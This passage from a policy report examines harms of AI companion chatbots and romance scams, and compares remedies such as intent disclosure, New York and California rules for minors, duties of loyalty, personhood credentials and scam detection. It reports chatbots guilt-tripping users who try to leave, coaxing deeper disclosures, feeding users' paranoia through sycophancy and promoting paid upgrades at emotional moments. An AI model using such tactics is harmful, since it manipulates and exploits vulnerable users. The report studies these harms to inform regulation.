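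Long-term users might respond more strongly to these tactics than people who had known the AI for 15 minutes. De Freitas argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to people's urge to look after others, so leaving means giving up comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. He expects the tactics to work better on attached users, but he hasn't tested this.

### Who gets the secrets

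A person who confides in a companion chatbot also confides in the company that runs it. Users often understand this. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companions such as Replika and found that they didn't expect the AI to judge them and spoke freely to it, but were wary of the company. Some held back their deepest secrets or details that could identify them. Even so, many felt uncertain or powerless about what happened to their data.

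People tend to become less cautious as the relationship deepens. Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI and found that their boundaries loosened as they became closer to it. Sometimes the AI partner encouraged them to reveal more. The company behind a companion app both runs the AI that asks about a childhood trauma and stores the answer, whereas a person who asks the same question is usually separate from the business that stores their messages.

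Kirk's participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and the warmer AI raised that by 2.5 points. The increase matters less than the high starting point, since people were already willing to tell a cool, formal AI a lot.

Regulators have acted on privacy more readily than on attachment. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in 2023 and fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and without a working age check.

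### False beliefs

A chatbot that agrees too readily can strengthen beliefs unrelated to whether it is human. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) tested their idea that this happens through a feedback loop. They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Across 300 short conversations about a worrying event at work, each side's paranoia increased the other's.

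The simulation shows that a chatbot can drift towards a user's suspicions, but not that a real person would drift too, because the "user" was a model following instructions. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. These cases don't establish whether the chatbot caused the illness or a developing illness led the person to the chatbot. The researchers think people with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. They think socially anxious people may also be at risk because a chatbot never rejects them. Someone who avoids friends also loses contact with the people most likely to question a strange idea.

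Long use can also change what people believe about AI itself. After four weeks with Kirk's warmer versions, people were about five points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings. A single conversation had no such effect. An AI label wouldn't contradict this belief, and it isn't plainly false, since whether any AI is conscious is an open question. But people reached it because researchers had made the AI friendlier, which is poor evidence either way.

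### When the company changes or withdraws the product

Companies can change a companion overnight, and users can grieve for the old one even though they always knew it was software. De Freitas describes research on Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from around the time OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but the Replika change led to more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion completely. Users who had described either product as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health.

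The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a beloved pet more. They felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. People are often wrong about how they will feel, but the posts written after real changes support these predictions.

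The grief people can feel when a company changes their AI companion is hard for regulators to address, because the change may be meant to make the companion safer. Removing sexual content or making a chatbot less flattering could cause this grief even as it protects other users.

### Spending under emotional pressure

No study seems to have measured how much people spend because a companion pleaded with them or hinted at affection. De Freitas and colleagues measured time and messages, which bring in money only indirectly, for example through advertisements. All the apps they tested except Flourish sold premium extras.

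The clearest allegation concerns Replika. In January 2025, three US campaign groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, complained to the FTC that Replika's developer had made misleading health claims and designed the product to foster dependence. They alleged that its chatbots promoted paid upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments. If this is true, the promotions resemble a romance scam's request for money more than an ordinary subscription page, although, unlike in a scam, the buyer knows the seller is a company and gets a product in return.

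### The Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. The New York Times reported that he knew the chatbot wasn't a real person, and that a line above the chats told users that everything the characters say is made up. If so, he already knew what disclosure of AI identity could have told him.

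Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, and she also sued the company's founders and Google. The company replied that the First Amendment protected it and compared the case to lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful-death claim, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). WUFT (2025) reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive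 that output.

The ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused the death, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The legal scholar Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or whether a disclaimer was an adequate warning.

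Suicide usually has several causes, and a lawsuit presents one side's account of them. The case is better evidence that a young user can become dangerously attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is an AI than of how often this happens. In her Senate testimony (2025), Garcia objected to much more than a missing label, including chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

### The case for leaving adults alone

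Many adults say that AI companions help them, and some of the evidence supports them. Relief that lasts only an evening is still worth having. In one study, students who used Replika became less lonely than students who got standard psychological support activities, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. These users can't know what would otherwise have happened, but if even a few are right, banning such products could also lead to deaths.

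People also have different alternatives to an AI companion. A first-year student can text a classmate, but a housebound widower may have nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian trial, thinks AI companions could be valuable for people like him.

Most of the month-long trials told people to use an AI, whereas real users choose to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the support has an advantage only for people who chose it. If that is right, the trials may underestimate what willing users gain. But the same research found that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it, and Kirk's warmer AI made people more interested in having an AI companion in future. A company can therefore help create the preference it then claims to respect. This is also true of coffee and video games, and few people think it justifies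 taking them away from adults.

Adults are free to make choices that lower their measured wellbeing, such as living alone or staying in a dull marriage. This argument from autonomy is strong when the choice is whether to have an AI partner. It is a much weaker defence of selling users' confidences or guilt-tripping them when they try to log off, because users didn't choose those things and would probably refuse them if asked. The argument is also weak when the user is 14 years old.

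Another danger is treating an unusual attachment to an AI as an illness. Such attachments may not be very unusual. In a January 2026 survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC (2026), 23% of people under 40 said they had an AI that served as psychological support, a friend or a lover. These relationships were more common among people who felt lonely or unwell, but lonely people have good reason to look for company. Suh and colleagues cite critics who argue that heavy use of ChatGPT shouldn't count as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to the rest of a person's life.

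Stigma also causes harm. Ma and colleagues found that some people were ashamed to discuss their AI relationships, much as romance scam victims are ashamed to report the scam. Someone who expects ridicule or a diagnosis is less likely to tell a friend or doctor when the relationship starts to go wrong.

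## What could protect people better than an identity label?

For people who already know they are writing to an AI, rules limiting what it may do could help more than notices that it is an AI. People who don't know need other protection, because whoever is deceiving them will probably ignore such rules. No single proposal covers all four situations: a hidden AI, a person who lets an AI write their messages, a companion chatbot, and an AI agent that writes to others.

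### Revealing aims and interests

A rule requiring intent disclosure might make a companion app state that its chatbot has instructions to keep users chatting, or that the company earns a commission on gifts the chatbot suggests. Such disclosure suits companion users, who know they are talking to a chatbot but may not have thought about why it behaves as it does. It could also help someone who gets an email from an AI agent. It won't help against scammers, who would never reveal their aim.

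In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing a chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence on people's policy views. But the researchers controlled the chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show how a real operator would react to having to reveal the chatbot's instructions. Research on human advisers suggests that this reaction can cancel out the benefit of disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid "estimators" to guess the value of a jar of coins accurately, with advice from people who had better information. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators were told about this conflict of interest. Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than if they hadn't known about the conflict. *When Sunlight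 Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported much the same result in a follow-up with Pittsburgh house prices.

The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or may feel that a warning frees them from the duty to be fair. In one follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest beforehand. A company that has told users its AI companion promotes paid upgrades might similarly feel free to have it promote them more aggressively.

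Declaring a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice rolls for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers would get a prize only if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser had declared it. People trusted the advice less after the declaration, but they felt that refusing would look like an accusation or an unwillingness to help.

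Companion users might feel this pressure more strongly, since many people are polite to a chatbot even when trying to leave, or less strongly, because there is no person to insult. In the dice experiments, people followed bad advice less often when they learned of the conflict privately from someone other than the adviser, when they chose in private, and when they had time to think. An intent disclosure should therefore probably come from the app rather than the companion's messages, with a delay before any purchase goes through.

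Other experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest improves advice, usually because people could see how earlier advice had turned out or could punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection applies well to AI companions, because a user can't easily tell whether "stay a little longer" is part of the character or a sales tactic.

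An auditor could read an AI's instructions because they exist in writing, unlike a doctor's motives. Companies might also drop instructions they would be embarrassed to publish. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public information rules work in areas such as health and safety, it is more often because companies change their behaviour than because readers do.

They also warn that declaring a conflict should not replace removing it. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three US campaign groups, takes this approach to users' data. The bill, which covers adults as well as children, would stop companies from selling chat logs or using them to target advertisements, and would limit emotional profiling. If a company can't make money from what someone wrote about their divorce, that person has less need to be told about the company's interest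 in it. The bill would do less about a company's interest in keeping subscribers attached. Companies would have to assess and publish the risk of emotional dependence, but they would have to switch off risky features only for minors.

### Notices tied to events

A timed reminder appears on schedule whether the user is planning dinner or describing a panic attack. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) calls for regular reminders instead of one-time notices, and for notices during emotionally heavy exchanges. Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works, has spent more than a year studying people who use chatbots for emotional support. Most participants knew they weren't talking to a human, so Oduro wants notices to explain the chatbot's limits, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence.

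For users in crisis, Oduro also proposes "downshifts", in which the chatbot makes the conversation less intense and directs the person to human help. This seems better than interrupting a desperate person to say they aren't talking to a human, the kind of reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. But Oduro's proposals come from research on how people use chatbots, not from a trial of the notices.

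Recognising a crisis also means analysing what people write for signs of distress. The model bill allows this by exempting safety checks from its limits on emotional profiling. Missing a crisis could lead to a death, but false alarms can also do harm. Someone who gets a hotline number every time they complain about work may stop confiding in the chatbot or stop reading the notices.

In a romance scam, the obvious moments for a notice are when the correspondent suggests moving to another app and when they ask for money. Notices at these moments would work equally well whether a person or an AI was writing, but a request for money is the stronger sign of a scam. For example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 correspondents on a dating site are fake. Suppose 90% of the fake ones and half of the genuine ones suggest moving to another app, while 80% of the fake ones and 1% of the genuine ones ask for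 money.

| Event | False correspondents | Genuine correspondents | Chance that the correspondent is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests another app | 180 | 4,900 | 3.5% |
| Asks for money | 160 | 98 | 62% |

The percentages are invented, but the real gap is probably large too, because ordinary daters swap phone numbers all the time and seldom ask a match for money. A site that treated every move to another app as a likely scam would nearly always be wrong.

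The dating site usually sees only the weaker sign. Gressel and colleagues found that scam groups encourage promising targets to move to encrypted apps, saying it's for privacy, and so away from the platform's safeguards. The scammers ask for money later, where the site can't see it. The bank can see the payment but not the months of messages that led to it, and by then many victims ignore warnings from banks and the police.

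A notice at the move could still tell people what to watch for, such as a sudden emergency or an investment tip. It would reach them before they had much to lose by believing the warning. They would be much less certain to remember it two months later, when someone they loved asked for help.

### Limits on what a chatbot may do with minors

New York and California have passed laws that go beyond notices and restrict how chatbots may behave with users under 18. New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) became law in September, and most of its duties begin in July 2027.

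The table compares some of their rules, using the text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) and GovBuddy's copy of the California law.

| Behaviour with a minor | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Banned, even for a fictional character | Restricted |
| Claiming a relationship | Banned for any personal relationship | Restricted for romantic interest or a claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
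| Flattery | Banned | Restricted if it is excessive for the context |
| Using personal details from earlier chats | Banned after 12 hours or in a new session | Off unless a parent changes the setting |
| Asking for purchases to keep the relationship going | Not listed | Restricted |
| Encouraging secrecy | Banned | Restricted |
| Long sessions | No time limit | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting |
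| Largest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

In California's law, "restricted" means that the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the behaviour, so a company that tried hard and failed might escape liability. New York's law has no such wording. California also lets families sue if a violation of certain duties causes actual harm, while New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

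New York's law covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, not only products sold as companions. It exempts research and productivity tools only if they can't respond on other topics. The law therefore protects a teenager who confides in a general assistant, whereas it was doubtful that the state's disclosure law did.

Under the memory rules, a chatbot can't bring up last week's job interview or quarrel with a parent, so it loses one of the main ways a correspondent comes to seem close. But memory can also protect a child. California exempts information the operator needs to keep the child safe. New York's text has no such exception, so a chatbot could arguably break the law by using what a child wrote about self-harm the day before.

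### Vague terms and age checks

In June, the trade group CCIA (2026) argued that an earlier draft of the New York bill was too vague for companies to know whether they were complying. It warned that the bill could rule out tutoring software that adapts to a pupil, creative writing tools and basic public health advice to stay at home. It also said teenagers could turn to foreign AI companions outside US law, and it wanted the age limit lowered to 13.

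CCIA represents technology companies, but some of its complaints are fair. The draft it criticised restricted flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final law bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", with no mention of safety, so telling a child that they asked a great question might be illegal. The ban on claiming to be a character with human emotions also seems to cover a chatbot that plays Sherlock Holmes for a school project.

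Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, has a similar concern. She told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's attorney general can write rules to clarify this, but the law takes effect in less than a month. According to California State Assembly staff, business groups also objected that the requirements of California's law were burdensome, and one argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups.

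Protecting minors also requires finding out who is a minor, which affects every adult. In New York, a chatbot may use the banned features only with someone whose age the operator has checked, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. The operator must offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it. The Business Council complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft was contradictory because it required age checks but defined a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The signed version still contains both provisions.

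In California, operators can either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that phones and computers will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then send each app the user's age bracket. The bracket reveals little about the user, but it will be wrong if a child uses a parent's account. When someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator may need a stricter check. The state's draft rules allow an official document, an age estimate from a picture of the user's face, or a cryptographic proof of age that reveals nothing else.

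An adult who is ashamed of having an AI partner may be unwilling to show the company a face or a passport, even if it promises to delete the record. Such users would have to accept a restricted companion or go to a less scrupulous provider. The age checks may also face a constitutional challenge. In November, the trade group NetChoice sued New York on free-speech grounds over its SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The chatbot law borrows its age-check methods from that act, though it has its own requirements in case those rules aren't in force.

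### Would the limits help?

The evidence for these limits is indirect but better than the evidence for reminders. In De Freitas's experiments, manipulative farewells kept people chatting longer. One app in his audit used none, so companies can do without them. In Kirk's trial, a warmer AI slightly increased the share of people who came to want it more while enjoying it less.

But that trial found no detectable effect of warmth on people's emotional or social health. The researchers assigned British adults to an AI, so teenagers who seek out a companion could react differently. The limits on manipulation therefore seem easier to justify than a ban on warmth. A 15-year-old gains nothing from a chatbot pleading with them to stay, but may benefit from being asked how they are feeling. New York's law forbids chatbots from asking this unless the user raises the subject.

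Neither law protects an adult whose age the operator has confirmed. Oduro wants limits on dependency-forming design for users of all ages, because people of any age can become dependent. Such limits would restrict choices adults may reasonably want to make, such as having an affectionate AI partner, so the case for them is strongest where the behaviour serves only the company.

### A duty of loyalty

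A legal duty of loyalty would require a company to put the user's interests ahead of its own, roughly as a trustee must with a beneficiary. Using a user's confession of loneliness to sell an upgrade would be an obvious breach. A court could also ask whether a tactic betrayed the user even if no law had mentioned it. Any list of banned behaviours, by contrast, will leave gaps, and a company can invent a new tactic faster than a legislature can ban it.

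Frei and Sparzynski credit the law professor Gaia Bernstein with suggesting such a duty for AI companions. Their version would require companies to keep users safe, respond to emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. They cite a North Carolina bill with similar duties, and a Vermont law against designs or uses of data that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use. Much of this is closer to a duty of care, which requires a company to avoid causing harm. A duty of loyalty is stricter about motive, because it could forbid a company from exploiting a user's confidences even when nobody could prove an injury.

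Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, similarly proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to users like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the behaviour that harms users. A law could require companies to put users first, but a company that earns more from dependent users would still be tempted to interpret their interests in its own favour.

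Users' interests are also hard to define. If someone wants to chat with a companion until three in the morning, loyalty might mean respecting that choice or encouraging them to sleep. Judges would have to decide such cases one at a time, so a duty of loyalty could be even vaguer than New York's list. The case for such a duty rests on legal argument and the experience of other professions, not on experiments with AI.

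The duty also does little to protect people who get messages from someone else's AI agent. An agent that is loyal to its user might serve that user best by hiding that it is an AI, or by exploiting a landlord's eagerness to find a tenant. Protecting recipients would require a separate duty of honesty toward them.

### Proof that a correspondent is human

Loyalty and conduct rules do little to restrain criminals. According to a figure that Gressel and colleagues cite, the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting. Another approach is to let honest people prove they are human, so that a correspondent who can't do so stands out.

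Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose in 2024. An organisation such as a government would check that someone is a real person, perhaps by meeting them, and issue each person only one digital credential. The person's phone could then use cryptography to show a dating site that its owner holds a credential, without revealing who they are. California's draft age rules allow a similar proof that someone is not a minor. A well-designed credential system would also stop websites from linking a person's accounts.

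Requiring a credential that proves a person stands behind each account would make it harder to run thousands of AI personas on an honest dating site, because each persona would need a different person's credential. It would help much less against a single patient scammer. A trafficked worker is a real person and could hold a genuine credential. So could anyone who lets an AI write for them, since the credential doesn't prove who wrote a message.

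Criminals could also buy or steal credentials. Gressel and colleagues report that scam groups often buy identities for $70 to $100 each to set up dating and social media profiles. Identities for 1,000 profiles would cost $70,000 to $100,000. Fiona, a scam victim Whitty describes, sent more than that in a weekend. Personhood credentials would probably cost more, since a person who sold one couldn't easily get another, but a gang might take them from its captives.

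How much privacy people lose depends on the design. Even if websites learn nothing about the holder, the issuer has to identify people or record something about their bodies to avoid issuing duplicates. People without official documents could lose access to dating sites or other services that require a credential. Victims might also trust a verified scammer more than an unverified one.

### Identifiers for AI agents

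An honest AI agent could instead prove that it is an AI. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024. An agent's message could include a code that the recipient's email program checks before showing a notice that names the provider and perhaps the user. The recipient would know it came from an AI without having to ask, and could find out whom to complain to if the agent misbehaved.

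The main weakness of identifiers is that an agent can leave them out. Dots, for example, can send email from the user's own account, so a message without an identifier could be from the user or from an agent that left it out. Identifiers would be most useful if the large providers attached them automatically and email programs displayed them, but they would still disappear when someone copied the text into another app.

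Agent identifiers also create a privacy risk. If every message from an agent carried the same identifier, companies could use it to link the user's dealings with a doctor, an employer and a dating site. Using a different identifier for each recipient would reduce this risk, but the provider would still need to be able to trace the agent after a serious complaint.

### Detecting a scam from the whole conversation

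Romance scams are hard to recognise from single messages because most of the messages are harmless. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested recognised none of 250 invented conversations as a scam, so the true detection rate for conversations like these is probably below about 1.2%. Such filters mostly check for obviously harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, so they would not flag a message asking how someone slept.

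The course of a conversation reveals more than an identity label does. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. They then suggested an encrypted app, wrote every day for weeks, and gradually presented themselves as successful investors. Genuine daters may do any one of these things, but few do all of them in that order. Software could look for this pattern across the whole exchange, whether a person or an AI was writing.

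The usefulness of a scam-warning system would depend mostly on how often it wrongly flagged genuine conversations. Suppose it caught 90% of scams and flagged 1% of genuine conversations. If 2% of conversations were scams, about a third of its warnings would be false. If only one in 1,000 were a scam, 92% of its warnings would be false. The system should therefore probably advise users and explain its warnings, rather than close accounts automatically. Scammers could also adapt, for example by waiting longer or asking about money less directly.

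A person's own phone is the best place to detect scams, because it can check messages that an encrypted app hides from everyone else, and the text needn't leave the device. Google added a scam detector like this to its Messages app in 2025. At launch it checked only conversations with people outside the user's contacts, which protects privacy but could miss a scammer the victim had saved as a contact weeks earlier. Sending private messages to a company's servers for analysis would allow more powerful detection, but it would expose every honest couple's messages to find a few scams.

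### Which measure suits which situation?

None of these measures does much about chatfishing, because the sender is a real person, can prove it, and usually wants what they claim to want. A match who wants to know who wrote the messages will probably have to ask the sender or meet them in person.

| Measure | Situation it mainly addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent disclosure | Companion chatbots and AI agents | Moderate for persuasion in one conversation, but declared conflicts of interest can backfire with human advisers |
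| Limits on using chats for profit | Companion chatbots | Weak, because the case rests on removing a motive |
| Notices and handovers in a crisis | Companion chatbots | Weak, based on research into how people use chatbots |
| Notices when a correspondent asks for money | Hidden AI in scams | Moderate, because stronger payment warnings prevent some fraud |
| Notices when a correspondent suggests another app | Hidden AI in scams | Weak, because genuine daters do this too |
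| Limits on manipulation | Companion chatbots used by minors | Moderate that the tactics work on adults, none yet on the new laws |
| Limits on warmth and memory | Companion chatbots used by minors | Weak and mixed |
| Duty of loyalty | Companion chatbots | Legal argument only |
| Personhood credentials | Hidden AI in large numbers | Technical argument only, with an obvious weakness against human scammers |
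| Identifiers for AI agents | AI agents | Technical argument only |
| Detection from the whole conversation | Hidden AI in scams | Good that the filters tested fail, weak that this would do better |
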